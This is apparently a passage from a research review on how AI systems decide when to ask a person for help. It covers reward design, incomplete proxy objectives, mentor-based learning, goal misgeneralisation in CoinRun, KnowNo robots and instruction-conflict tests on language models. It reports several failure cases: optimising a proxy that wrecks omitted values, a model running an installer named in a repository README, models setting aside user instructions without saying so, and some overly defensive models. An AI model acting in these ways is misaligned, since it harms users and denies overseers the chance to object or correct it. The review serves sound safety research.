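Asking beats caution only if the penalty for asking is less than 3. A wrong guess carries a penalty 50 higher than a right one, but the safe route already removes that danger, so an answer can only reduce the robot's penalty by 6 half of the time, or by 3 on average. When a cautious option exists, asking a person mostly makes the system more useful rather than safer.

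A question isn't always worth most when the robot is most unsure. If $p$ is the chance that lava is harmless, a correct answer saves an average of $6p$ compared with always taking the safe route and $44(1-p)$ compared with always taking the shortcut. Without asking, the robot would take whichever route was better on average, so the question is worth the smaller of these two amounts. Its value peaks at 5.28 when $p = 0.88$, where the two routes are equally good on average, although the robot is most unsure at $p = 0.5$.

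Alice can also be wrong. If she gives the wrong answer at rate $e$, following her advice has an expected cost of $7 + 25e + c$ at even odds. With $c = 0$, asking her is worse than taking the safe route if she errs more than 12% of the time, but it is still better than guessing that lava is harmless if she errs less than 88% of the time.

The worst-case planner takes the safe route whenever its sample contains a candidate in which lava is harmful. This is wasteful at $p = 0.99$, where the shortcut has an expected cost of only 4.5. The planner also doesn't reliably avoid lava. If harmful candidates have a probability of 1%, a sample of 50 will contain none about 60% of the time, and the robot will then cross the lava as if there were no risk.

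### Choosing the most informative question

*Active Inverse Reward Design* (Mindermann, Shah and colleagues, 2018) turns reward design into a series of questions. The system shows Alice a small set of reward functions and asks which would produce the best behaviour in the training environment. She can answer by comparing the behaviours, so this is a human tie-break rather than a permission prompt.

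In one example, Alice wants an agent to book flights. She prefers cheap flights but would pay $5 to avoid a stop and $3 to avoid flying overnight. She adjusts the reward until the agent correctly picks a $7 nonstop flight, then considers the job done. She hasn't penalised overnight flights, because the missing penalty hadn't yet caused a wrong choice. On its next task, the agent buys a cheap overnight flight that she doesn't want.

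Ordinary inverse reward design can't fix this, because her final reward shows only that the nonstop flight was the best one available. The active version has her compare options she would never have chosen. She chooses between two rewards that both ignore stops, one that picks a $6 overnight flight and one that picks an $8 daytime flight. She wants neither flight, but choosing the $8 one shows that she would pay more to avoid flying overnight.

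To choose a question $Q$, the system calculates how much it expects to learn about the true reward $r^*$ from the answer $a$, given the earlier questions and answers $D$:

$$\text{gain}(Q) = H[a \mid Q, D] - E_{r^*}\big[H[a \mid Q, r^*]\big]$$

$H$ is entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. The best question is one whose answer the system can't predict now but could predict if it knew what Alice wanted. Suppose the system gives each of two answers a probability of one half. If Alice's preferences fully determine her answer, the gain is $1 - 0 = 1$ bit. If she can't tell the options apart and flips a coin, the gain is $1 - 1 = 0$, so the question isn't worth asking.

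This measure does not account for the stakes. A question about aisle seats could yield as many bits as a question about lava. Information can even be useless for the decision at hand. In the route example, an answer from someone who errs 12% of the time carries about 0.47 bits, but following it gives the same expected loss as taking the safe route without asking. A system that asks only when the benefit outweighs the burden of asking would have to work out how the answer might change its actions.

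Mindermann and colleagues tested the method on flight choice and on navigation in a small grid. The system asked 20 questions in one training environment and then acted in 100 new ones. Asking about small sets of randomly chosen rewards led to better decisions than ordinary inverse reward design after as few as five questions, and actively chosen sets led to better decisions still. But a simulated Alice gave all the answers, and the system was given an exact model of how error-prone she was. The researchers also assumed, when comparing sets of different sizes, that she chose as well from a large set as from a small one, which they acknowledge is unrealistic.

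The method can't show what Alice thinks of lava if the training environment contains none, because every reward on the list then produces behaviour that doesn't involve lava. Mindermann and colleagues suggest designing the environments as well as the questions, but a person or procedure would still have to think of including lava.

### Revising an incomplete objective

A designer can also leave something out of an AI's proxy objective because it is hard to measure. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) studies what happens when a system keeps optimising the incomplete proxy, and whether it helps if a person can change the proxy along the way.

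In their model, a person cares about $L$ attributes of the world and always prefers more of each. Resources are limited, so more of one eventually means less of another. The proxy covers only some of the attributes, so the system gains by taking resources away from the rest. If it ever settles on a final state, every omitted attribute will be at its minimum.

They illustrate this with a content recommender whose designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. The true value is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares can't exceed 100. If the proxy includes only revenue and engagement, the system ends up with about 7.1 of each and none of the other two, for a total of 14.1. An even split among all four would give 5 of each, for a total of 20. The loss is limited here because lowering diversity below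 zero would not free any more resources.

Their main theorem gives the conditions under which utility falls without limit. Pushing the world far enough in any direction must make it either impossible or undesirable, and an omitted attribute must be able to fall far enough. Under these conditions, the system will eventually push utility below any given level, whichever incomplete proxy the person chose and however the system optimises it.

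A simple case shows how this can happen after a good start. Let $A$ be engagement and $W$ well-being, with $A + W \le 0$ as the resource limit, and let the true utility be

$$U = -2^{-A} - 2^{-W},$$

so that each extra unit of either attribute is worth half as much as the one before. Start at $A = -3$ and $W = 3$, where utility is about −8.1, and let the proxy be $A$ alone. As the system raises $A$ to 0, utility climbs to −2, the best possible value. But the proxy gives it no reason to stop. At $A = 3$ utility is back to −8.1, and at $A = 10$ it is about −1,024. Somebody who evaluated the proxy only in the early stages would have concluded that it worked well.

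If the person can check the world at regular intervals and change the proxy or switch the system off, the proxy only has to be right near the current state. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell have the person include in the proxy the attributes for which an extra unit of resources would currently do the most good. Small gains in this proxy then increase true utility. When the balance between attributes changes, the person chooses the proxy's attributes again. In the example, this means optimising engagement until $A = 0$ and then stopping.

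The guarantee requires the system to be efficient, meaning that it gives up an omitted attribute only when this frees resources for the proxy. A wasteful system could destroy any amount of well-being for a tiny increase in engagement before the next check, and the best guarantee against such a system comes from switching it off immediately. The system must also be slow relative to the checks. If engagement rose by 10 units between checks, utility would fall from −8.1 to about −128 before the person could respond.

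The person also has a difficult task. They must see the whole state of the world, know which attributes matter most at that moment, and value them correctly in the new proxy. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell leave limits on human rationality to future work. In the recommender example, the designers left out community well-being because it was so hard to measure, and a person who reviews the system later will have the same difficulty.

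An alternative is a system that leaves every omitted attribute unchanged, so that any gain in the proxy is a real gain. Combined with regular revision of the proxy, this leads to the best possible state. But the system must avoid affecting many things that nobody has listed.

### How often an agent must ask

Ideally, an agent would need a person less and less as it learned. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, ask when this is possible if some mistakes are irreparable. In each round, their agent sees a situation and either acts or queries a mentor, who shows it what they would do. The payoff $\mu_t$ is the chance of avoiding catastrophe in round $t$, given that none has happened yet. The chance of getting through all $T$ rounds is the product

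$$\prod_{t=1}^{T} \mu_t.$$

Because the chances of avoiding catastrophe in each round are multiplied together, a high average isn't enough. An agent that is 99.9% safe in each round has only a 37% chance of getting through 1,000 rounds without a catastrophe. The agent's regret is the mentor's chance of avoiding catastrophe over all the rounds minus its own. Plaut and colleagues want both this regret and the share of rounds in which the agent asks to approach zero as $T$ grows. The agent learns only from the mentor and never observes the payoffs, because in reality people see whether a disaster happened but not how likely it was.

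To learn anything about situations in which it hasn't asked, the agent must be able to generalise. The model assumes that what the mentor would do in a similar situation $x'$ is nearly as safe in the current situation $x$:

$$|\mu_t(x, \pi^m(x)) - \mu_t(x, \pi^m(x'))| \le L\,\|x - x'\|$$

Here $\pi^m$ is the mentor's policy and $L$ limits how quickly the danger can grow with distance.

Even with this assumption, worst-case regret in the general case approaches 1 if the share of rounds with a query shrinks to zero. This means that in some environments the mentor is certain to avoid catastrophe and the agent is almost certain to cause it.

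The proof divides the possible situations into many sections, and which of two actions is safer varies independently from one section to the next. The agent learns nothing about the other sections by asking in one, so it has to guess wherever it hasn't asked. Suppose there are a million rounds, 10,000 sections and 1,000 queries, with $L = 1$. The agent has asked in at most a tenth of the sections, so it guesses in about 900,000 rounds and gets about 450,000 of them wrong. Each mistake adds an average risk of 0.0025%, which leaves the agent with about a 0.001% chance of avoiding catastrophe over all the rounds.

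The result changes if the mentor's policy comes from a class that is simple enough to learn. It is enough for the class to have a finite Littlestone dimension, which means that a good learner makes only a limited number of mistakes even when an adversary chooses the situations. A finite VC dimension, a looser measure of how varied the policies in a class can be, is also enough if the situations aren't too concentrated on a few cases.

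Plaut and colleagues give an algorithm whose regret and query rate both approach zero. It keeps a weight for each candidate policy, queries the mentor at random times, and shifts weight towards the policies that match the answers. It also asks whenever the current situation is too far from every earlier query in which the mentor took the action it is considering. The weights limit the number of mistakes, while asking in unfamiliar situations limits how dangerous each mistake can be.

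The mentor doesn't have to be perfect, but their policy must be fixed and they must answer every query. The agent must also know which class the policy belongs to. A person who gets tired, or who answers the same question differently on different days, doesn't fit the model.

The guarantee is also only relative to the mentor. If the mentor's policy would eventually lead to catastrophe, an agent that also causes one may have little regret. Plaut and colleagues think high-stakes applications should have a mentor who is almost always safe, and suggest that it may be better to avoid an application if no such person exists.

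### When an action can't be undone

An agent that only avoids catastrophe may not accomplish much. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends the result to agents that must also earn rewards, in environments where one action can permanently rule out better outcomes.

The "Heaven or Hell" problem illustrates the difficulty. An agent has two actions, one of which leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever. If it can learn only by trying them, it can't tell which is which before choosing, and it can't undo a wrong choice. A mentor can show it the right action.

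Some earlier work judges an agent only on how well it does in the situations it has reached. An agent in Hell does well by that standard, because nothing it does there makes any difference. Plaut and colleagues instead compare the agent's total reward with what the mentor would have earned from the same starting point. If the mentor would have gone to Heaven, an agent in Hell falls further behind in every round.

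They prove that an agent can keep both its total regret and its number of queries growing more slowly than the number of rounds, even with infinitely many possible states and no resets. The algorithm is much the same as before. In the proof, they treat the added chance of ending up in a worse state as a chance of catastrophe, and this chance over the whole run shrinks to zero as $T$ grows. A catastrophe can lose at most the reward from all $T$ rounds, so the average loss per round also shrinks to zero.

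As before, the mentor's policy must be fixed and come from a known, learnable class, though it need not be optimal. Copying what the mentor did in a similar state must also lead to similar next states.

The bound on queries grows roughly as $T^{(2n+1)/(2n+2)}$, where $T$ is the number of rounds and $n$ is the number of dimensions needed to describe a state. Reducing the bound on queries per round to a tenth takes 10,000 times as many rounds when $n = 1$ and $10^{22}$ times as many when $n = 10$. Plaut and colleagues acknowledge that the algorithm isn't ready for practical use and suggest that starting the agent with existing data could significantly reduce the number of queries.

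The algorithm also needs exact distances between states, which amounts to a perfect detector of unfamiliar situations, and building one remains an open problem. In CoinRun, for example, moving the coin barely changes the screen, so an agent that judges familiarity by appearance might never ask about the coin's new position.

### How much a fixed objective has to contain

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, consider a very capable agent with an objective that the designer fixes in advance and that scores only outcomes, not the actions that lead to them. They calculate a minimum for how much information about the designer's preferences this objective must contain if the agent is to avoid catastrophe. By catastrophe they mean performance below a threshold $V^\dagger$, which is no higher than what the best policy chosen without any knowledge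 would achieve. The bound is

$$I \ge \frac{1}{p_{\text{att}}}\; d_{KL}\big(V^\dagger \,\|\, \bar V + \bar\sigma/2\big).$$

Here $I$ is the information in bits, and $\bar V$ and $\bar\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the true reward when the agent optimises the best objective that is unrelated to the designer's wishes. The function $d_{KL}$ measures how far apart two probabilities are, and it grows as $\bar V + \bar\sigma/2$ approaches zero. The term $p_{\text{att}}$ is the highest chance, averaged over environments, that a capable agent could bring about any one chosen outcome. It matters because the designer doesn't know in advance which outcomes will be achievable, and so must list many alternatives.

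For an agent that maintains a company's software, Marklund and colleagues suggest, as an illustration, that the designer might need to specify millions or billions of outcomes, each of which might take terabytes. The bound can be far smaller. With $V^\dagger = 0.5$, $\bar V + \bar\sigma/2 = 0.001$ and $p_{\text{att}}$ at one in a million, the bound is about 4 million bits, or half a megabyte. Because $d_{KL}$ grows only logarithmically as safe outcomes become rarer, the bound for a single outcome would reach terabytes only if safe outcomes were almost inconceivably rare.

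The theorem also assumes that knowing the value of one outcome reveals nothing about any other. A second version lets the agent generalise perfectly within known groups of similar outcomes, but not between groups.

These results strengthen the case against optimising a fixed, incomplete objective as hard as possible, and suggest that a designer can't repair such an objective with a handful of questions. A yes-or-no answer carries at most one bit, so even the half-megabyte case would take at least 4 million answers. Less capable agents need less information. Marklund and colleagues prove that, under a mild condition, some proxy improves on acting without knowledge however few bits the designer provides, if the agent optimises it weakly enough.

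The bound doesn't contradict the results of Plaut and colleagues, because their agent learns to copy a mentor's actions instead of optimising a score for outcomes. But their agent is only guaranteed to do about as well as the mentor, whereas people want outcome-based objectives for tasks that nobody knows how to do.

The bound also assumes that, apart from what the designer wants, the objective contains no information about the environment the agent will face. A person who answers at the moment of decision can consider only the achievable outcomes, so the bound no longer applies. They still have to recognise which of those outcomes are safe, and that will be hardest when the agent has found a strategy no human would have thought of.

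## Experiments with game-playing agents, image classifiers and robots

In the mathematical models, an agent can measure how unfamiliar a situation is, and somebody answers whenever it asks. Researchers have tested how well real systems recognise unfamiliar situations and how much an answer helps, mostly with small systems whose training they control. A correct answer usually improved the systems' behaviour, but the game-playing agents were poor at recognising when they needed one.

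### A coin that never moved

*Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced CoinRun, a simple platform game. A character starts at the far left of each level and has to get past obstacles to reach a single coin at the far right. Hitting an obstacle kills the character, and the coin is the only source of reward.

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on game levels where a coin was always at the right-hand end, so "get the coin" and "go right" earned the same reward. When tested on levels with the coin in a random place, the agents still dodged the obstacles but generally ignored the coin and carried on to the end.

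The agents had two parts, an "actor" that chose moves and a "critic" that estimated how much reward lay ahead. The critic's estimate was highest near the end wall, and a visible coin made no discernible difference to it. Langosco and colleagues then made the wall permeable. The actor went straight through all 114 times it reached the wall, although the critic gave its highest estimates for positions just in front of it. The two parts had learned different proxies, so a person who inspected the critic to learn what the agent was pursuing would have got the wrong answer.

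In another test, an agent learned to reach a yellow line in a maze, and then had to choose between a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem 89% of the time. Its training did not indicate whether colour or shape mattered.

Designers can prevent the CoinRun failure if they foresee it. Placing the coin at random in 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the failure. Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment and found that agents trained with coins anywhere in the last 20% of the level could find them anywhere. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) automates part of this with an adversary that picks training levels on which the agent falls furthest short of the best possible reward. If a mouse learns to run to the corner where the cheese has always been, the adversary moves the cheese. The adversary can only change features of the levels that the designers have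 made variable.

Other recent work tries to predict or prevent agents learning the wrong goal. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) aims to predict from an agent's training history which goal it will pursue when two goals require different actions. Designers could use such predictions to decide what to settle before they release the agent. *GIFT* (2026) bases a robot's reward on a person's high-level intent instead of on correlations in the training examples.

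### What one human answer added

Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, let the agent run into the ambiguity and then resolved it. Their Algorithm for Concept Extrapolation (ACE) works in five steps:

1. The agent trains on levels with the coin at the right-hand end, and records which situations earned a reward.
2. It explores 50 levels with randomly placed coins, without receiving any reward, and saves what it sees in the first 50 timesteps.
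3. ACE compares the new images with the old ones and produces two candidate reward functions, one for reaching the right-hand end and one for getting the coin.
4. A person sees two images, each of which scores highly under one candidate, and picks the one that shows success.
5. The agent trains for another 100,000 timesteps on the new levels, with the chosen candidate as its reward.

The person's choice breaks the tie and supplies one bit of information. A "prudent" version of the agent maximises the average of the two candidates without asking the person. Armstrong and colleagues used 50,000 levels to compare both versions with a standard agent and with a baseline that moves and jumps to the right at random.

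| Agent | Levels in which it got the coin |
|---|---|
| Simple baseline | 55.50% |
| Standard agent | 59.13% |
| Prudent ACE agent, pursuing both candidates | 65.42% |
| ACE agent after one bit of human feedback | 71.70% |

The baseline gets the coin only when it happens to run into it. The standard agent does slightly better, probably because it has learned to avoid monsters and lava. Noticing the ambiguity and pursuing both candidate objectives adds about 6.3 percentage points, and a human's answer about which one is intended adds another 6.3.

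The prudent policy does well partly because CoinRun lets an agent pursue both possible goals, by running to the wall and then coming back for the coin. Some tasks don't allow this. For example, an agent can't both archive and delete the same message.

If the person picks the wrong image, the agent will presumably do about as well as the standard agent, at 59%. Asking would then beat the prudent policy as long as the person is right slightly more than half of the time.

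Some of the improvement could come from the extra practice on the new levels, although this lasted only 100,000 timesteps, compared with 200 million in the original training. The agent's behaviour also suggests that its goal had changed. In one level it went back for a coin it had passed, whereas the standard agent kept jumping against the right-hand wall.

ACE is proprietary, and Armstrong and one of his co-authors worked for Aligned AI, the company behind it, so the experiment was not an independent test. Armstrong and colleagues report no study of people making the choice, and write only that the human "would" select the right image. This seems likely when one picture shows the character reaching a coin, but many real choices are less obvious. Even with the right answer, the agent missed the coin in 28% of levels. The paper suggests that ACE could scale to a full solution of goal misgeneralisation,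 but a test on one game is far from enough to support that.

### Where the options come from

A tie-break works only if the right option is among the candidates. In the AXRP podcast interview *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*, Armstrong describes a system that learns from pictures of smiling people with the word "happy" on them and unsmiling people with the word "sad". If it later gains the ability to change the text, it can produce a frowning face marked "happy", and the original labels don't show whether that should count as happy. Armstrong calls this breakdown "model splintering". Concept extrapolation means extending the old goal sensibly to the new situation.

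Armstrong points out that seeing only two candidates here requires human judgement. In a picture of one zero above another, people see a top digit and a bottom digit, but a classifier could use any curve of either digit to tell zeros from ones. New, unlabelled pictures narrow the possibilities by showing which features can vary independently, so the options depend on what the system happens to encounter. If every coin in ACE's 50 exploratory levels had landed near the right-hand wall, ACE might not have formed the second candidate, and the person would then have had no choice to make.

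*Diversify and Disambiguate* (Lee, Yao and Finn, 2022) presents a method for classifiers that also finds several readings and then asks which is right. In its main example, a classifier has seen only cows on grass and camels on sand, so it could tell them apart by the animal or by the background. Ordinary training picks one without reporting the other. This matters in medicine, where many chest X-rays of patients with a collapsed lung also show the drain that doctors inserted to treat it. A classifier that has learned to look for the drain will do badly on patients who haven't yet been treated.

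In the "diversify" stage, Lee and colleagues train a network with several outputs, or heads, each of which makes its own predictions. Training minimises

$$\sum_i \Big[ E_i + \lambda_1 \sum_{j \neq i} I_{ij} + \lambda_2 R_i \Big],$$

where $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ are weights. $E_i$ penalises head $i$'s mistakes on the labelled pictures, so every head has to fit the training data. $I_{ij}$ is the mutual information between the predictions of heads $i$ and $j$ on unlabelled pictures from the new setting, which measures how much one prediction reveals about the other. $R_i$ discourages head $i$ from giving all the new pictures the same label.

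Simply rewarding disagreement wouldn't work, because a head that always predicted the opposite of another would still be using the same feature. Suppose the new pictures contain equal numbers of cows and camels on each background. A head that classifies by animal and one that classifies by background agree on half of the pictures, and the mutual information between their predictions is zero. If two heads always agree or always disagree, it is one bit.

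In the "disambiguate" stage, the system ranks the new pictures by how much the heads disagree about them and requests labels for the top few. It then keeps the head that labels the most of these correctly, and a single picture of a cow in the desert could be enough to identify it.

Lee and colleagues tested this on pictures of waterbirds and landbirds in which the background always matched the bird during training. They measured accuracy on the combination of bird and background that each classifier got wrong most often. Their method reached 82.4%, against 34.8% for two classifiers trained independently. Using labels to choose between two independent classifiers raised the figure only to 36.0%, so labels barely helped unless the system had first found two truly different readings of the training data. Once it had, four labels were enough to beat two fine-tuning methods that used 128.

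The method needs unlabelled examples from the new setting, which designers may not have before something goes wrong. The answers came from the datasets' own labels, so the experiments don't measure how often a person would choose the wrong head. The method also did worse than a rival on photographs of celebrities. When researchers tuned both with group labels, it reached 55.0% accuracy on the hardest group and the rival reached 81.1%.

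*Test-Time Alignment via Hypothesis Reweighting* (2024) uses a similar idea for reward models, which score a language model's answers. It attaches 100 heads to a small language model and gives each head $k$ a weight that falls with its error $\mathcal{L}_k$ on a few labelled examples:

$$w_k \propto \exp(-\mathcal{L}_k/\tau)$$

Here $\tau$ controls how strongly the weights favour the best heads. Weighting all the heads equally did no better than the original model. Unlike the prudent agent in CoinRun, this system did not benefit from having several interpretations until it had examples for choosing between them.

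### Agents that asked too late

ACE finds the ambiguity in a separate stage. *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, by Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), studied whether an ordinary CoinRun agent could recognise during play that it needed help. The researchers trained a second agent on levels with randomly placed coins and used it in place of a human supervisor. Whenever the first agent asked for help, this expert chose its next action. The help was broader than an answer to "coin or wall?", since the expert could also steer the agent past a monster.

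Trinh and colleagues first used the agent's uncertainty about its next move to decide when it should ask for help. They tried five measures of uncertainty, such as the probability of the agent's most likely action, and set the thresholds for asking from its behaviour in training. Across 1,000 test levels, the agent did better with each measure than with no help, even when it asked very rarely, and no measure did significantly better than another.

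But the agent asked mostly at the far right wall, after it had passed the coin, and rarely at the coin itself. A likely reason is that levels had always ended at the wall in training, so the agent had no experience of what to do next. In CoinRun the agent can usually turn back, but an agent that asks only after deleting the wrong files may be unable to recover them.

Trinh and colleagues then tried an anomaly detector, which learns what normal observations look like and triggers a request when a new one is too different. It did clearly better than the uncertainty measures when it used the agent's internal representation of the screen, but only slightly better when it used the raw image, perhaps because a coin takes up so few pixels.

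An agent that asked for help at random, with a fixed probability at each timestep, did better than agents using any of the uncertainty measures and roughly as well as those using anomaly detectors. Trinh and colleagues suspect that random requests work well because they are spread over the whole level, which lets the expert step in before the agent goes wrong. Since random requests can work this well, an agent's improvement with help doesn't show that it noticed a problem.

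To find out what was missing, they trained two more policies to decide when to ask, this time directly on the test levels. Designers don't normally have the test conditions in advance, so nobody could use such policies in practice, but the policies show what good timing could achieve. Both did far better than every other method, and even better than the expert playing alone.

| What the policy saw | Asked when the coin was present | Asked when it was absent |
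|---|---|---|
| The screen | 11.4% of the time | 0% |
| The agent's internal representation | 6.1% of the time | 13.4% |

The policy that saw the screen requested help when a coin appeared in the middle of the level. The policy that saw only the agent's internal representation requested help near ledges, where many of the coins happened to be, regardless of the coin's position. Trinh and colleagues conclude that the agent's internal state doesn't represent the coin. The agent didn't need to detect the coin in training because running right always led to it, so it couldn't be uncertain about whether the coin mattered. This fits Langosco and colleagues' finding that the coin made no difference to the critic's output.

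More training in the same levels wouldn't fix this, since it would give the agent no new reason to represent the coin. Large language models learn from much more varied data and are less likely to lack such a basic concept, so this explanation may not apply to current AI agents.

### Tests in more environments

*Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh and colleagues, 2025) extended the work to 19 environments, including grid mazes, video games and a simulated robot arm. The researchers compared 23 methods for deciding when an agent should hand control to an expert and when to take it back. Each timestep under the expert's control reduced the score, and they repeated the tests with several different penalties.

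The agent doesn't meet the expert or the new conditions before the test, so it is hard to decide in advance how readily it should ask for help. Danesh and colleagues therefore simulate this situation on the training tasks, using a half-trained copy of the agent as the novice and the fully trained agent as the expert. Methods that used this simulation did better as a group than the others in 14 of the 19 environments.

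No method performed best in more than three environments, and asking at random, at a rate chosen in the rehearsal, again beat more sophisticated methods in several environments. Policies trained on the test conditions did substantially better in 10 environments, so there was plenty of room for improvement.

In 15 of 19 environments, the specially trained policies that saw the raw observations did better than those that saw only the agent's internal features or action probabilities. This suggests that an agent trained only to act alone learns little usable information about when it needs help, in CoinRun or elsewhere. Measures based on the agent's action probabilities significantly outperformed the anomaly detector in 10 environments, whereas Trinh and colleagues found the reverse in CoinRun.

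All the experts were programs, which Danesh and colleagues acknowledge may not capture the variability and biases of human operators. They also decided against using human judgement as the standard for when an agent should ask, because people find it hard to tell exactly when an AI needs help. This difficulty is a problem for any safeguard that relies on a supervisor to step in unasked.

### Robots that ask when several options remain

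Robots that plan with language models can put the possible readings of an instruction into words. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) describes KnowNo, a system built on this ability. In the paper's example, a user tells a kitchen robot to "place the bowl in the microwave" when a plastic bowl and a metal bowl are on the counter. The metal bowl could damage the microwave or start a fire.

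KnowNo goes through four steps:

1. A language model proposes four possible actions, and the system adds a fifth choice, "an option not listed here".
2. The model gives each option a score for how likely it is to be the right one.
3. The system removes every option whose score is below a threshold.
4. If one option remains, the robot carries it out. If more than one remains, it asks a person to choose.

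The extra option partly makes up for a list that leaves out what the person wants. If it passes the threshold and none of the other options is right, the person can supply the correct action.

The threshold comes from a statistical method called conformal prediction. The researchers collect $N$ example situations and mark the correct option in each. For the $i$th situation, let $\kappa_i$ be 1 minus the model's score for the correct option, so a large $\kappa_i$ means the model had little confidence in that option. If the user accepts a failure rate of $\epsilon$, the system sorts these values from smallest to largest and sets $\hat q$ to the value at position $\lceil (N+1)(1-\epsilon) \rceil$. It then keeps every option with a score of at least $1 - \hat q$.

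With 400 examples and $\epsilon = 0.15$, $\hat q$ is the 341st value. (Ren and colleagues adjust $\epsilon$ slightly so that they can reuse one set of examples for many new tasks.) Suppose $\hat q$ is 0.8. The robot then keeps the options that score at least 0.2. If the plastic bowl scores 0.5 and the metal bowl 0.3, it keeps both and asks which to use. If the scores are 0.85 and 0.1, it keeps only the plastic bowl and uses it without asking.

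For new situations of the same kind as the examples, the correct option remains among the options kept with a probability of at least $1-\epsilon$, even if the model's scores are badly calibrated. A worse model just leads to more questions. In the kitchen tasks, the robot asked for help 67% of the time with Google's PaLM-2L and 86% of the time with OpenAI's GPT-3.5, which Ren and colleagues found was biased towards certain answer letters.

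With a target of 85%, the real kitchen robot chose a correct plan in 87% of trials and completed the task in 76%, since it sometimes failed to carry out a good plan. Without help, the figures were 62% and 51%. A simpler method of deciding when to ask for help needed it 81% of the time to reach the same rate of correct plans. In another test, a robot arm that sorted toy food completed 74% of its tasks with help and 38% without. It asked for help at 58% of steps and at least once in 92% of trials, so the person could do little else.

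With an 85% target, the guarantee allows the correct option to be missing up to 15% of the time, and if a single wrong option remains, the robot acts without asking. The target also counts fetching the wrong drink and putting metal in the microwave as equal failures. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) recommends calibrating separately for decisions whose failures differ in severity. KnowNo also assumes that the model has a correct description of the objects, so the robot can't ask about a metal bowl that its vision system has labelled as plastic.

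KnowNo also assumes that the person answers correctly. In the kitchen test, the robot asked 67% of the time, so a person who answered one in ten questions wrongly could lower its success rate by up to about 7 percentage points. *Adaptive Question Generation for Ambiguous Robot Instructions Based on Information Gain* (2026) addresses this problem by designing questions that are informative and easy to answer.

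Later work has tested the method on harder tasks and tried to reduce the number of questions. *AmbiK* (2025) repeated the KnowNo experiment with a newer version of GPT-3.5 and found a similar trade-off. The model had a success rate of 79% and asked questions in 80% of cases. KnowNo and the other methods did much worse on *AmbiK*'s own kitchen tasks, which are more complex, although the two sets of scores aren't directly comparable. *CoFineLLM* (2025) trains the language model so that fewer options pass the threshold, which substantially reduced how often the robot needed help.

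The number of surviving options doesn't show why the model is unsure. The user may not have said which bowl they want, or the model may not know whether a bowl is safe to heat. The user can easily say which bowl they want but may know no more than the model about safety. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* lists work that separates ambiguity from difficulty in this way.

*Real-Time Service Robot Replanning via Simple Button Interaction for Improved Task Success* (2026) gives the user a button to intervene when the robot doesn't recognise a failure and so can't ask about it. This works only if the user is watching and can see the mistake in time.

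## Tests of language models given conflicting goals or instructions

Language models often receive instructions, sometimes from different people, that no single response can satisfy. AI companies try to settle these conflicts in advance by ranking the sources of instructions. OpenAI, for example, ranks its own instructions first, then developers', then users'. To apply such a ranking, a model has to notice the conflict, work out who gave each instruction, and follow the one that ranks higher. Even if it does all this, it may not tell the user that it ignored part of a request, which leaves the user no chance to object.

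### Following a priority order

*Improving Instruction Hierarchy by Learning from Goal-Goal Conflicts* (Chen, Kariyappa and colleagues, 2026) divides a task into goals, which state what to accomplish, and constraints, which limit how to do it. In a request to summarise a paper in exactly three bullet points, the summary is the goal and the three-bullet format is the constraint. The paper reports that existing training sets from OpenAI and NVIDIA included conflicts between two constraints and between a constraint and a goal, but none between two goals.

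To fill this gap, they wrote pairs of instructions that operate on each other. In one pair, the system message, which ranks higher, tells the model to put the user's message inside XML tags (labels marking where a piece of text begins and ends). The user's message tells the model to swap the capital and small letters in the system message. A model that follows the ranking treats the user's message as text and puts tags around it, while one that doesn't will swap the letters.

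Short programs can carry out both operations, so Chen and colleagues could compute the right and wrong answers exactly. They trained two small models on 9,544 of these pairs and then tested them on four sets of more realistic conflicts. Their main measure is

$$\text{conflict resistance} = \frac{A^{\text{conflict}}}{A^{\text{reference}}},$$

where $A$ is performance on the higher-priority task, with and without a conflicting instruction. A model that succeeds in 80% of cases without a conflict and 60% with one would score 75%. Training raised the average score by 34.3 percentage points for Qwen3.5-9B and 19.4 for Gemma4-12B-it. Average performance on tasks without conflicts changed by less than two points.

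In one test, a user asked for an analysis of a code repository whose README contained an instruction to run an installer. Qwen tried to run the installer before training, but after training it summarised the repository and asked before running anything, even though its training examples involved only text transformations.

The score depends on whether the model completes the higher-priority task, so a model could get a perfect score without telling the user that it had set an instruction aside. Some models that were also trained on the older kinds of conflict scored above 100%, which means they did better with a conflict than without one. Chen and colleagues see this as a sign of excessive defensiveness and suggest mixing ordinary requests into the training.

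### Noticing a conflict and reporting it

Ranking instructions by their source can't help when the conflicting instructions come from the same user. *ConInstruct* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested models on such cases. The researchers added one to six contradictions to each of 100 long requests for emails, plans, stories and similar texts. One request asks for an email of exactly five sentences and later requires at least ten. It also specifies the opening phrase and then asks for an apology at the start.

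They first asked models directly whether a request contained a conflict. They scored the answers with

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R},$$

where $P$ is the share of the model's alarms that were correct and $R$ is the share of conflicts it caught. Random guessing would score about 49%. With one conflict per request, DeepSeek-R1 scored 91.5%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 87.3% and GPT-4o scored 84.9%. Most open models with fewer than seven billion parameters did no better than guessing. Conflicts between two constraints of the same type, such as two lengths, were generally easier to spot than conflicts between different types. Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged 92.7% on the first kind and 74.6% on the second.

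The researchers then gave the models the conflicting requests without asking about conflicts. When a request contained one or two conflicts, GPT-4o responded without mentioning them in 97.5% of cases. Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned the problem most often, but in only 45% of cases. In 36% it asked the user what to do, and in 9% it settled the conflict itself and said so. DeepSeek-R1, the best at detecting conflicts, usually didn't mention them. The Claude models were more likely to mention a problem when a request contained more conflicts. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did so in 32% of responses to requests with one or two conflicts and in 64% with five or six.

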